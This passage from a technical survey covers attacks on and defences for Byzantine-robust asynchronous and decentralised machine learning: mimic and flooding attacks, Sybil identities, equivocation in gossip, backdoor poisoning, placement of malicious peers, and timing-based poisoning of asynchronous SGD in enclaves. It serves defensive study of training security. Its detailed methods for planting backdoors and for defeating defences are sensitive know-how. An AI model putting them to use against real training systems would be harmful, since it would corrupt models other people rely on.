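Copying an honest update can also be harmful. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) describe a mimic attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, where all the malicious workers copy the updates of one chosen honest worker. The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them malicious. Two further rules in the table are the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and centred clipping, which caps the length of each update's deviation from a reference point and then averages the results.

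| Rule | Accuracy, workers hold similar data | Accuracy, workers hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

When workers hold similar data, any honest update is representative of the others, so copying one changes little. Copying matters more when their data differ, because the copied worker's data may cover only a few of the digits. Five copies raise that worker's share of the plain average from 5% to 24%, which training can tolerate, but under Krum they can determine the result round after round. Robust rules can also lose accuracy on uneven data without an attacker. In a separate test with 20 honest workers and some digits much rarer than others, the median reached 80.4% accuracy and the mean 98.8%.

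Because the copied update is a real one, no check of its content can show that it is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging small random groups of updates, then applying the robust rule to the group averages. These averages resemble each other more than the single updates do, so the rule is less likely to favour one worker, but one bad update corrupts its whole group's average. Grouping is also only a partial defence. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a variant of the attack that copies an unusual honest update with other honest updates close by. Among five attacks, this variant was often the most damaging, including against this kind of grouping.

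These tests were synchronous, so the attacker needed a separate worker for each copy. If a buffer doesn't limit each worker to one slot, a single worker could supply all five copies.

### Influence by frequency

A worker doesn't have to repeat itself exactly to count more than once. It can simply send more updates than the others. If a share δ of the workers is malicious and each sends r times as often as an honest worker, their share of all updates is

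δr / (δr + 1 − δ)

For δ = 10% and r = 5, the malicious share of updates is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Limiting the number of malicious workers therefore does not limit the number of malicious updates.

| Malicious workers | Same speed | 5 times as often | 10 times as often | 100 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 81% | 98% |

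Honest phones in Meta's system differed in speed by as much as the last column shows, so a high update rate alone does not prove malice. A malicious worker can skip training and send noise, or an old update with small changes, as fast as its connection allows. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this a flooding attack in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*.

In *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proved that a server must limit how many updates in a row it accepts from one worker if honest updates can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Without a limit, no training method can withstand even one Byzantine worker, because that worker might supply every update the server accepts.

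Many proofs nevertheless count malicious workers. In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2025) argue that asynchronous training calls for counting malicious updates instead, and they assume that these stay below half of the total throughout training. Their server keeps the latest update from each worker and combines them with a robust rule, such as a weighted median, in which each worker's weight is the number of updates it has sent. This makes good use of fast honest workers, and in their tests it was more accurate than weighting all workers equally. But a worker can also gain weight by flooding the server with updates, and once it has sent more than half of the total, it controls the weighted median.

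Their experiments did not cover that case. In one, 8 of 17 workers were malicious but supplied only 30% or 40% of the updates. Otsuka and colleagues object that such assumptions leave out the main difficulty, because a real attacker decides how often to send updates.

### Recognising a message the server has already counted

Sequence numbers prevent the server from applying an accidentally resent update twice. Each worker numbers its updates. The server stores the highest number it has accepted from each worker and drops any update whose number is not higher. It should still acknowledge a dropped duplicate, or the worker will keep resending it. If updates can arrive out of order, the server needs a list of recent numbers instead of only the highest, so that it doesn't reject update 7 because update 8 arrived first.

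SwitchML needs very little memory. For each piece of the model, the switch records which workers have contributed and keeps a copy of the previous result. It ignores a repeated contribution and, if the sum is already complete, sends the stored result again. A single bit is enough to distinguish the current piece from the previous one, because the switch waits for every worker before moving on, so no worker can fall more than one piece behind. An asynchronous server doesn't wait for every worker, so a resent update might arrive a hundred versions later. The server has to identify updates by full numbers and keep those numbers for as long as a worker might resend.

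It also has to save these numbers together with the model. If it saves a model that contains update 7 but crashes before it saves the number 7, it will accept update 7 again after the restart.

If messages carry only sequence numbers, an attacker can resend an old message with a new number. A digital signature can prevent this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone can check it. The signature has to cover the worker's identity, the model version and the sequence number as well as the update. If it covered only the update, an attacker could intercept an honest worker's message and change the number, and the signature would still be valid.

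Signatures prevent outsiders from replaying a worker's messages, but they don't stop the worker itself, which holds the key. The worker can take its own gradient from last week, label it with a new message number and the current model version, and sign it to produce a valid new message. The server can limit the damage by accepting only one update per download of the model.

To catch repeated content, the server can store a fingerprint of each accepted update, a short code computed from all its numbers. It can then reject any update with a known fingerprint, even one sent under a different identity. However, changing a single weight in its last decimal place gives a completely different fingerprint, and such changes hardly affect Krum. If the two copies in the example above are 4.99 and 5.01 instead of 5, no two updates are equal, but Krum selects 4.99 with a score of 0.98.

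Rejecting updates that are merely similar to earlier ones can also reject honest updates, because workers with similar data send similar updates. If a copier has a faster connection than the worker it copies, its copy arrives first and the server rejects the original. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot compare updates, but it can still check the numbers and signatures on the messages.

None of these checks helps D in the four-peer example, because B's and C's messages are different, correctly signed and new, but both contain A's change. D could remove the duplicate only if B and C forwarded A's change separately, labelled with its origin, which would require more traffic and more records.

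### Merging models instead of adding changes

Duplicates do less harm if the server mixes each worker's whole model into its own, as FedAsync does, rather than adding the worker's change. Suppose the server's model is w = 1, and a worker's step takes its copy from 1 to −0.2. If the server adds the change of −1.2 three times, w goes to −0.2, −1.4 and −2.6. If the server instead moves w halfway towards the worker's model each time, w goes to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05. However many copies arrive, w never goes past −0.2.

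This protects against overshooting but not against excess influence. After ten copies, only 0.1% of the server's previous model is left, so the other workers' contributions are almost gone. If the worker's model is malicious, the server ends up with a malicious model. Merging doesn't make peers' updates count equally either. If D averages its own model w with those of B and C, it gets w + (2a + b + c)/3. The total change is smaller than before, but A's update still has twice the weight of B's or C's.

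### Limits per identity

Since message checks cannot stop a worker from sending many new-looking updates, some systems limit how much each worker can contribute. Kardam, by Damaskinos and colleagues, does this with a frequency filter. The server looks at the last 2f accepted updates plus the new one, and rejects the new one if any f workers together sent more than f of these 2f + 1 updates. Honest workers therefore supply at least f + 1 of every 2f + 1 consecutive accepted updates.

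In effect, the filter requires any 2f + 1 accepted updates in a row to come from different workers. If one worker appeared twice, that worker and any f − 1 others would account for f + 1 updates, one more than the filter allows. With f = 3, a worker has to wait until the server has accepted updates from six others. If only six workers are fast, they have to wait for a slow one, which brings back much of the synchronisation barrier. In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the filter is too harsh, since it can lead to workers taking turns in shuffled order. Kardam also has a second filter, which checks how fast gradients change. In the tests in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), Kardam's filters rejected honest and malicious updates at about the same rate.

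Otsuka and colleagues use a softer limit in their method, Throttle. In each round, a worker's first update has weight 1/n, and its later ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on. However many it sends, its total weight in the round stays below

1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The server also limits the length of each update, since otherwise a worker could make up for a small weight by sending a huge update. With ten workers and q = 11, a flooder's total weight is at most 0.2. If the nine others report once each, that is at most 18% of the combined weight. With q = 2, the flooder's total can reach 1.1, and its share can reach 55%. A larger q protects better but brings the method closer to synchronous training.

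In the published algorithm, a round ends and the weights reset to 1/n only when every worker has reported. A malicious worker could prevent the round from ever ending by sending nothing, and the honest workers' updates would shrink towards zero.

Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, also worry that fast workers will dominate. They keep training in rounds, even though messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, and make recently silent workers more likely to be selected, so that each worker is equally represented on average.

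All these limits depend on knowing who sent an update. *Zeno++* (2019) objects that Byzantine workers can fake their identities, which would make Kardam's per-worker records useless. Signatures prevent a worker from posing as another registered worker, but not from registering many times. An attacker with ten Sybil identities gets ten first updates in each of Throttle's rounds and ten places in Kardam's window, and can send a slightly different version of the same update from each identity. An operator can make this more expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit for each identity, but the attacker's influence then depends on how many deposits it can afford.

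## Peers that hold different versions of the model

Most of the checks above compare an update with the server's current version of the model. Peers that train without a server have only their own copies. A peer can count its own steps, but its 80th version differs from another peer's 80th version. A receiver therefore can't use the staleness τ to judge how outdated an update is, and the distance between the copies matters more.

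### One gossip step on four peers

Peers keep their copies of the model close together by gossip, which means repeatedly averaging them with their neighbours' copies. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) describes the classic asynchronous form, which has no shared clock. Each peer activates at random times and averages its model with that of one randomly chosen neighbour. In the synchronous form, all peers exchange models in rounds.

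Disagreement is the average squared distance of the peers' models from their mean w̄:

disagreement = (1/n) · [‖w₁ − w̄‖² + … + ‖wₙ − w̄‖²]

Suppose four peers form a ring, A–B–C–D and back to A, and each model is a single number. In one synchronous step, every peer replaces its model with the average of its own and its two neighbours' models.

| Peer | Before | Models it averages | After |
|---|---|---|---|
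| A | 0 | 12, 0, 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0, 3, 9 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 3, 9, 12 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 9, 12, 0 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | | 6 |
| Disagreement | 22.5 | | 2.5 |

Each gossip step in this ring leaves the mean unchanged and reduces disagreement to a ninth of its previous value, whatever the starting values. Larger and sparser networks mix more slowly. Between gossip steps, each peer trains on its own data, which pushes the copies apart again.

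### What disagreement gives an attacker

Now suppose D is malicious and sends −9 to A and 18 to C, telling each that the value is its model. Sending different values to different peers is called equivocation. A moves to −2, B to 4 and C to 10. The mean of the three honest peers stays at 4, but their disagreement rises from 14 to 24. If D had sent its true model, 12, to both, the disagreement would have fallen to 2.9.

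A cannot recognise the false value by its distance from A's own model, because the −9 is 9 away and D's true model would have been 12 away. Any limit strict enough to reject the false value would also reject the true one. If the peers took the median instead of the average, A, B and C would each keep their own value, so D could no longer drive them apart, but they would also stop moving closer together.

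Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* that a server can look for outliers in the whole population because it sees all the workers' updates at once. A peer sees only a small and changing sample, and the share of malicious models in that sample can be higher than in the network. For example, D is a quarter of the ring but supplies a third of the models that A combines.

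Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that this local share determines how well robust rules work. For two of the five rules they analysed, the error bound becomes infinite when a third of the models a peer combines are poisoned. In one experiment, ten peers learned to recognise handwritten digits, and each had images of only one digit. One peer trained on false labels, labelling each digit b as 9 − b. Plain weighted averaging stayed accurate on both networks tested, while all five robust rules did much worse on one of them. But this attacker followed the protocol and changed only its labels, which limits how much it can distort its model. Weighted averaging has no protection against a peer that sends arbitrary numbers.

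Peers can reduce their exposure to malicious peers by choosing whom they request models from. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each peer requests models from s randomly chosen peers in every round and combines them with a robust rule. A malicious peer can still send different models to different peers, but only to those that request one. The necessary s grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers. For at least a 90% chance that no honest peer draws a malicious majority in 1,000 rounds, when 10% of peers are malicious, the paper's formula gives s = 663 for 100,000 peers and s = 732 for a million. For 100 peers it gives 455, so the formula is useful only for large networks. In experiments with up to 20% malicious peers, the method was about as accurate as exchanging models between all peers.

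El Mrini and colleagues assume a shared clock. Without one, when a malicious peer ignores a request, the sender cannot tell whether an answer is still coming.

### Why a peer can wait for only n − f messages

Suppose n peers can all exchange messages, up to f of them are malicious, and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A peer that waits for all n models may wait forever, because one malicious peer can stay silent. It can safely wait for at most n − f models, including its own.

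However, the f models it leaves out may all be honest. If the malicious peers answer immediately while f honest peers are slow, the n − f models include f malicious ones and only n − 2f honest ones.

With ten peers, three of them malicious, each peer waits for seven models. Three of these may be malicious, making up 43% of the models it combines, although only 30% of the peers are malicious. The other four come from the seven honest peers, and another peer may receive a different four. The two sets are guaranteed to share at least one model, or at least n − 3f when f of n peers are malicious. With a deadline that all honest messages meet, every peer would receive all seven honest models, and the malicious share could not exceed 30%.

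If n = 3f, two honest peers may have no honest model in common. Suppose A and B are honest, M is malicious, and messages between A and B are slow. Each can wait for only two models, its own and M's. M sends A a copy of A's model and sends B a copy of B's. A cannot rule out that B is malicious and has gone silent, so it has to settle on the model it shares with M. B does the same, and the two never agree.

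*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) proves that this limit applies to every asynchronous method, so none can tolerate f malicious peers out of n if n ≤ 3f. The proof covers peers with different data and malicious peers that send conflicting messages to different peers. It assumes that every pair of peers can communicate and that messages between honest peers eventually arrive. The paper also shows that collaborative training is equivalent to a problem it calls averaging agreement, in which honest peers start with different vectors and must end up with nearly the same one, close to the average of their starting vectors.

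It gives two solutions. The first, minimum-diameter averaging, averages the group of received vectors whose two most distant members are closest together. Its accuracy is within a constant factor of the best possible. The second tolerates more malicious peers by combining the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents equivocation.

| Method | Asynchronous | Most malicious peers in 100 | Synchronous | Most malicious peers in 100 |
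|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 6f + 1 | 16 | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 24 |
| Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 33 | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 |

Either method loses about a third of its tolerance without the deadline. LEARN, the training algorithm built on these methods, needs a lot of computation. The number of gradients grows as 1/ε⁵, where ε is the target for the remaining error, so halving the error takes 32 times as many gradients, compared with four times as many for ordinary SGD.

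### MoNNA

MoNNA, the algorithm in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), brings the growth back to 1/ε² but tolerates fewer malicious peers. An honest peer takes three steps in each iteration.

1. **Momentum.** The peer computes a gradient g on its own data and updates a running average, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, with β = 0.99 in the experiments. It then moves its model a short distance against m. Averaging over many batches removes much of the random noise, so honest models differ less and a malicious model has less room to hide among them.
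2. **Signed echo broadcast.** The peer sends the new model to all the others and waits until it has n − f − 1 of theirs.
3. **Nearest-neighbour averaging.** The peer drops the f received models that are furthest from its own, and averages the rest with its own.

For example, suppose one of six peers is malicious. A peer whose model is 5 receives 4, 6, 7 and −20. It drops −20, the model farthest from its own, and averages the rest with its own to get 5.5. If the honest models it receives are instead 4, 6 and 9, the attacker can send 8. The peer then drops the honest 9 and gets 5.75, whereas the average of the four honest models, including its own, is 6. The damage is small because the peer keeps a malicious model only if it drops an honest one at least as far from its own. The disagreement between honest peers therefore limits how much harm an attacker can do in one step.

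The broadcast prevents a malicious peer from getting two different models accepted in the same iteration. The sender signs its model together with its identity and the iteration number. Each recipient checks that this is the first model it has received from that sender for that iteration, then signs it and returns the signature. Once the sender has enough signatures, it forwards them to everyone, and the recipients check them before accepting the model.

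With ten peers, three of them malicious, the sender needs seven signatures, including its own. Two conflicting models would need 14 signatures, so at least four peers would have to sign both. Honest peers sign only the first one they see, so the three malicious peers are too few to get both models accepted. A malicious sender can still withhold the signatures from some peers, which then never accept its model. It can also send the same harmful model to everyone.

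Preventing equivocation mainly adds delay, because a model is accepted after three trips across the network instead of one. It adds little bandwidth, since with ten peers each iteration involves the same 90 full-model transfers as it would without the protocol, plus 180 messages that carry only signatures. The full-model transfers are already a burden, because every peer sends its model to every other peer and the total grows with the square of the number of peers.

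With n peers, f of them malicious, MoNNA's convergence proof requires only one round of averaging per iteration if n ≥ 11f. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that each round then multiplies disagreement by at most 9.88f/(n − f). With 100 peers, this factor is 0.52 for five malicious peers and 0.98 for nine, so near the limit the bound guarantees almost no reduction in disagreement. MoNNA can also tolerate any f with n > 5f, but it then needs more gradients and several rounds of averaging per iteration.

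MoNNA was tested on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, including three malicious ones whose models always arrived first. The experiment used one round of averaging, for which the proof allows fewer than three malicious peers. Under all four attacks, MoNNA nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers. An earlier method based on clipping matched MoNNA when the attackers used flipped labels, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, under two other attacks. LEARN, whose original experiments included no attacks, also ended near 10% although it computed 20 times as many gradients.

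MoNNA is asynchronous in the sense that messages can take any length of time, but its peers number their iterations, combine only models from the same iteration and ignore those that arrive too late. In this respect it is closer to semi-synchronous training than to gossip, where a peer merges a model whenever it arrives.

### Poisoning in gossip learning

In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker can achieve when peers merge models as they arrive. They simulated 100 or 150 peers, 30% of them malicious, that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 250 images each. The malicious peers tried to plant a backdoor that would make honest peers' models read any digit with a certain nine-pixel pattern as a 0. They added the pattern to 20% of their images and labelled these as 0, but otherwise followed the protocol.

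In the algorithm Pham and colleagues attacked, a peer can save bandwidth by splitting its model into S parts and sending one at a time. When peers sent whole models (S = 1), the backdoor spread easily and the attack also reduced accuracy on normal images. With eight or more parts and malicious peers in random positions, the backdoor worked on roughly 10% to 20% of marked images in four of the five network types, still 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. Pham and colleagues suggest that splitting dilutes the weights that respond to the pattern.

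In the fifth type of network, which had a few hubs with many connections, the attacker's position made a large difference. Moving the malicious peers from random positions to the hubs raised the backdoor's success by 48 percentage points on average and lowered normal accuracy by 38. In a network of 150 peers, 40 malicious peers in random positions did only about 5% more harm than 20 at the hubs.

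Pham and colleagues also simulated peers that were online only 20% of the time. The final results changed little, except that the attack on whole models became weaker. But the malicious peers were offline as often as the honest ones, and a real attacker has good reason to stay online. If the malicious peers, which are 30% of the network, were always online, they would make up 68% of the peers present at any time. The researchers left this case for later work.

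### Testing a model on private data

A peer that cannot judge a model by comparing it with others can test the model on the peer's own data. Gregoriadis and colleagues use this test for search engines whose users train a shared ranking model from their clicks. After each search, a user's machine updates its model and sends it to a few random peers. In a simulation with 100 peers, 20 of them malicious, the strongest of three standard attacks reduced ranking quality from 0.42 to 0.09 after 30,000 searches, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

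Their defence, RankGuard, compares how well the received model and the peer's current model explain the user's past clicks, after correcting for the fact that people tend to click on the top results. For every past search it computes the difference between the two scores. If there are N searches and the differences have mean X̄ and standard deviation s, the peer computes

t = √N · X̄ / s

and merges the received model with weight

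α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κt))

where κ controls how sharply the weight responds. Suppose κ = 1, N = 100, X̄ = −0.02 and s = 0.1, so the received model is slightly worse. Then t = −2 and the model gets a weight of 12%. If it were better by the same amount, it would get 88%.

This test does not depend on the model's age or its distance from other models, so disagreement between peers does not weaken it. A late model that still helps the user gets a high weight. However, the formula gives new users little protection. For a user with only four past searches, the same harmful model would get a weight of 40%. The rule also does not limit repeated copies of a model. At a constant weight of 12%, ten copies in a row would move the peer about 72% of the way to the harmful model.

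RankGuard outperformed all the other defences in most of the settings Gregoriadis and colleagues tried, including against an attack designed to defeat it. They simulated one search per peer in each round, so malicious peers could not gain influence by sending more often. RankGuard also requires private data that show whether a model is good, and clicks do this better for search rankings than most data would for a general-purpose model.

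### Where malicious peers sit

In many networks, an attacker gains more by choosing which peers to control than by improving the attack itself, and Pham and colleagues' hubs are one example. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) calculate how much influence a set of malicious peers has over the honest ones. In their gossip rule, neighbours i and j give each other's models the weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where d is a peer's number of neighbours, and each peer gives the remaining weight to its own model. Their influence score is the total weight with which malicious models reach honest peers over all rounds, both directly and through other peers, divided by the number of honest peers.

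In a line of four peers, A–B–C–D, neighbours give each other a weight of 1/3. In the first round, a malicious A reaches only B, whereas a malicious B reaches both A and C. After two rounds, the scores are 0.26 for A and 0.44 for B. In larger networks, the highest-scoring set of malicious peers is harder to find because two well-connected peers may influence the same neighbours. Gabrielli and Tolomei add malicious peers one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most, and then try swapping them for others.

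The experiments testing this result used networks of 50 peers, five of them malicious, that trained for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had similar numbers of connections but different shapes. In one attack, the malicious peers added the same large vector to their models to lower accuracy. In the other, they planted a backdoor.

| Network | Accuracy lost, random positions | Accuracy lost, optimised positions | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, most connected peers | Backdoor success, optimised |
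|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| A few large hubs | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Links between nearby peers | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

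An attacker's position matters most in networks with hubs or a core, where peers chosen at random usually don't include the influential ones. Taking over the most connected peers works well in those networks, but it works no better than choosing peers at random in networks where peers connect only to others nearby.

Gabrielli and Tolomei then re-examined BALANCE, a defence in which a peer rejects any model too far from its own. They used 20 peers, four of them malicious, and kept the networks from BALANCE's original evaluation. Moving the malicious peers to optimised positions, with no other change, raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring. The original evaluation had therefore made the defence look much safer than it was. In some cases the backdoor even succeeded more often against BALANCE than against plain averaging.

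These experiments used synchronous rounds and a fixed network that the attacker knew completely. They don't show whether the effect would be stronger or weaker if peers held very different versions of the model. But researchers still often test defences against randomly placed attackers, as in *FedSharp* (2026), where peers form a ring and each receives models from several predecessors. Suppose a ring has 20 peers, four of them malicious, and each peer receives models from the four before it. Random placement puts all four malicious peers side by side in 0.4% of cases. An attacker who can choose positions can do this every time, and then controls every model the next peer receives.

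El Mrini and colleagues and Gregoriadis and colleagues both change neighbours at random during training, which makes a fixed position much less valuable to an attacker. This works only if the selection is truly random. Gregoriadis and colleagues assume an unbiased sampling service and leave it to other methods to protect that service against Sybil identities.

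## Poisoning by timing alone

An attacker who changes no data and controls no worker can still corrupt a model by choosing when honest workers run. Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Game of Threads* (2020) and called it an asynchronous poisoning attack. Their workers are threads, parts of one program that run at the same time on a single computer and update the same weights in shared memory, as in HOGWILD!.

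Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, had already studied a hostile scheduler, but only as a cause of delay. In their example, two threads minimise w²/2. Both compute a gradient at the starting point, and the scheduler then pauses one of them while the other takes τ steps. If training starts at w = 1 and there is no noise, the paused thread's gradient finally moves the model to

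w = (1 − η)^τ − η

With η = 0.1 and τ = 50, the late gradient moves w from 0.005 to −0.095, which is about as far from the minimum as it was after 22 steps. Alistarh and colleagues proved that such a scheduler can slow training in proportion to τ unless the learning rate is reduced. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed that a scheduler can also damage the finished model and bias it towards a class the attacker chooses.

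### What an enclave leaves to its host

The victim is a customer who rents a cloud computer to train a model but does not trust the provider. The customer therefore trains inside an enclave, a part of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. Before training starts, the processor signs a statement of which code the enclave has loaded, and the enclave can check the training data against a known fingerprint. The provider cannot change the examples, labels or weights, so ordinary data poisoning fails.

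The host's operating system still decides when each thread runs. In ordinary SGD with a fixed random seed, this timing affects only how fast training runs, because the code and data determine a single result. Asynchronous SGD can produce many models from the same code and data, depending on the order in which threads apply their updates. The signed statement does not limit which of these models the customer gets.

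Some versions of the attack also require the host to know which classes are in a thread's current batch. An enclave hides the contents of memory, but the pattern of memory accesses can still leak. If the labels are public, for instance because the customer has added a public dataset, this pattern can reveal which classes the batch contains.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues studied Intel's SGX, which protects a single application. Newer enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, but they too leave scheduling to the host. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that the host can pause and resume the protected machine at will, and that AMD's guarantees exclude availability and interference with timing. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) showed that the host's remaining control can be enough to break integrity. They bypassed password checks by sending interrupts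 at chosen moments to virtual machines protected by AMD's or Intel's technology.

Neither of these works tested asynchronous training. In the newer design, the operating system inside the protected machine assigns threads to virtual processors, so the host probably has less precise control over individual threads than under SGX. The host can still stop a virtual processor, which stops whichever thread is running on it.

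### Three ways to turn a pause into a harmful update

Training programs usually lower the learning rate as the model improves. In the experiments, the rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 after 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and to 0.001 after 250. Each thread kept its own copy of the rate.

**Outdated learning rate.** A thread that the host paused before the first drop still uses 0.1 when it resumes, so its steps are 100 times too large. For example, the loss 50w²/2 has gradient 50w. At a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies w by 0.95, moving it slowly towards the minimum. At 0.1, each step multiplies w by −4, so w goes from 1 to −4 and then to 16. Each of these steps starts in the direction of the minimum, but the outdated learning rate makes it overshoot, even if the gradient has a staleness of 0.

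**Uneven batch.** Large steps alone damage the model unpredictably. To favour one class, the host pauses a thread that has happened to draw a batch with too many examples of that class. Such a batch pushes the model towards predicting the class more often. Other batches normally balance this small push, but at 100 times the current learning rate it has a lasting effect. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 images contains about six from each. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues calculated that in 200 epochs on 50,000 images, one or two batches will by chance have about 30% of their images (19 or more) from a given class.

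**Aligned updates.** The host can also poison the model without using an outdated learning rate, by letting many threads compute gradients from the same version of the model and then having them apply these one after another. If N gradients point the same way, they act like one gradient applied at N times the learning rate, just as N copies of a gradient would. A synchronous server also receives N gradients from one version, but it averages them, so the model takes only one normal step.

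Near the end of training, gradients from random batches point in different directions and largely cancel. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even large numbers of stale updates had no noticeable effect on accuracy at this stage. Gradients from batches with too many examples of the same class point in more similar directions, so this version of the attack also uses such batches.

Convergence proofs that assume honest delays offer little protection here. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (2022) gives the example of one worker that needs a microsecond per gradient and another that needs a second. Almost every step then uses a fresh gradient, so the rare late ones should do little harm. But a hostile scheduler can choose which gradient is late and when it arrives. *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* (2026) points out that the tightest guarantees assume delays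 independent of the data, and a host that pauses a thread because of its batch violates this assumption. The same paper proves convergence for a momentum method when delays depend on the data, but its analysis covers late gradients, not threads that use an outdated learning rate.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until its accuracy was above 90%, then applied the malicious updates at epoch 350. With an outdated learning rate and arbitrary batches, accuracy fell further with each additional update from a single thread. It usually took several updates to reduce the model to the accuracy of an untrained one, about 10% for ten equally common classes. LeNet-5, a smaller network, took fewer updates.

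The next table shows the results for uneven batches. Each class makes up 10% of the test images, so an unbiased model should predict it about 10% of the time. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Chosen class | One paused thread, batch of 32 with a 40% share of the class | Two paused threads, batches of 64 with a 30% share | Four paused threads, batches of 128 with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
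| Class 1 | 23.1% of predictions | 32.9% | 11.1% |
| Class 3 | 37.3% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| Class 7 | 36.4% | 36.6% | 17.3% |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% is therefore at the top of a wide range. With batches of 128, the attack hardly affected class 1. *Game of threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, 2019), a master's thesis on the same attack, had reported at most a doubling of the normal rate.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of threads, because batch size and the share of the chosen class also change. In the wider set of tests, the bias generally increased with the share of the chosen class up to 50% and became unpredictable above that. Large batches gave cleaner results. With batches of 32, adding threads tended to make the model diverge.

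A simple accuracy test would reveal the strongest of these attacks. If a model assigns 37.3% of the images to a class that contains only 10% of them, it must get at least 27.3% of all images wrong, so its accuracy is at most 72.7%, compared with more than 90% before the attack. A well-made backdoor would cause a much less visible change.

In the tests of aligned updates, the model started with an accuracy of 93% and predicted the chosen class 9.7% of the time. Every thread used the current, low learning rate and a batch size of 32. The tests used 100 to 1,000 threads when the chosen class made up 20% or 30% of each batch, and 20 to 50 threads when it made up the whole batch. Bias generally increased with the number of threads, and it took fewer threads to lower accuracy when the batches were more uneven.

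Batches of a single class practically never occur by chance. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect about 1,000 batches in which one class makes up at least 28%, so they consider the results for 30% realistic. The number of threads may limit the attacker more than the supply of batches does, because the attacker cannot use more threads than the customer's program runs.

They never attacked a complete training run inside an enclave, because no public framework for asynchronous training in SGX existed. For the accuracy results, they loaded a trained model and applied the malicious updates directly. They showed separately, on a real SGX processor, that a host can recognise an uneven batch and delay the right thread, but the program they used for this did not compute gradients. It is plausible that the two parts of the attack would work together.

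### Why the attack has to come near the end

Honest training usually repairs the damage because the data are still correct, so every later gradient is computed at the damaged weights and points towards a lower loss. In the example with the loss 50w²/2, a single malicious step takes w from 1 to −4. Each honest step at the current learning rate then reduces the error by 5%, so after 28 steps w is closer to the minimum than before the attack. In a real network, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observed that the loss jumps after a malicious update and then either falls again slowly or never recovers.

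An attacker who wants a reliable result therefore has to make the last updates before training stops. The host is well placed to do this because it can see when the other threads finish. A customer who notices the damage could train for longer, but the host could repeat the attack if the training stays on the same computer.

Recovery can also take a long time. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used genuine images and labels but controlled the order the model received them in. They attacked a ResNet-18 only during epoch 10, sorting its batches from low to high loss. After 90 more epochs of normal training, accuracy was still 3% lower.

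The order of updates matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose batch A has the loss w²/2 and batch B has (w − 1)²/2, so A pulls w towards 0 and B pulls it towards 1. With w = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, A followed by B gives 0.625, whereas B followed by A gives 0.375, so the later batch has more influence. The gap between the two results is the square of the learning rate, which is 0.25 here but would be a millionth at a learning rate of 0.001. An attacker who controls the order throughout training can add up many such effects.

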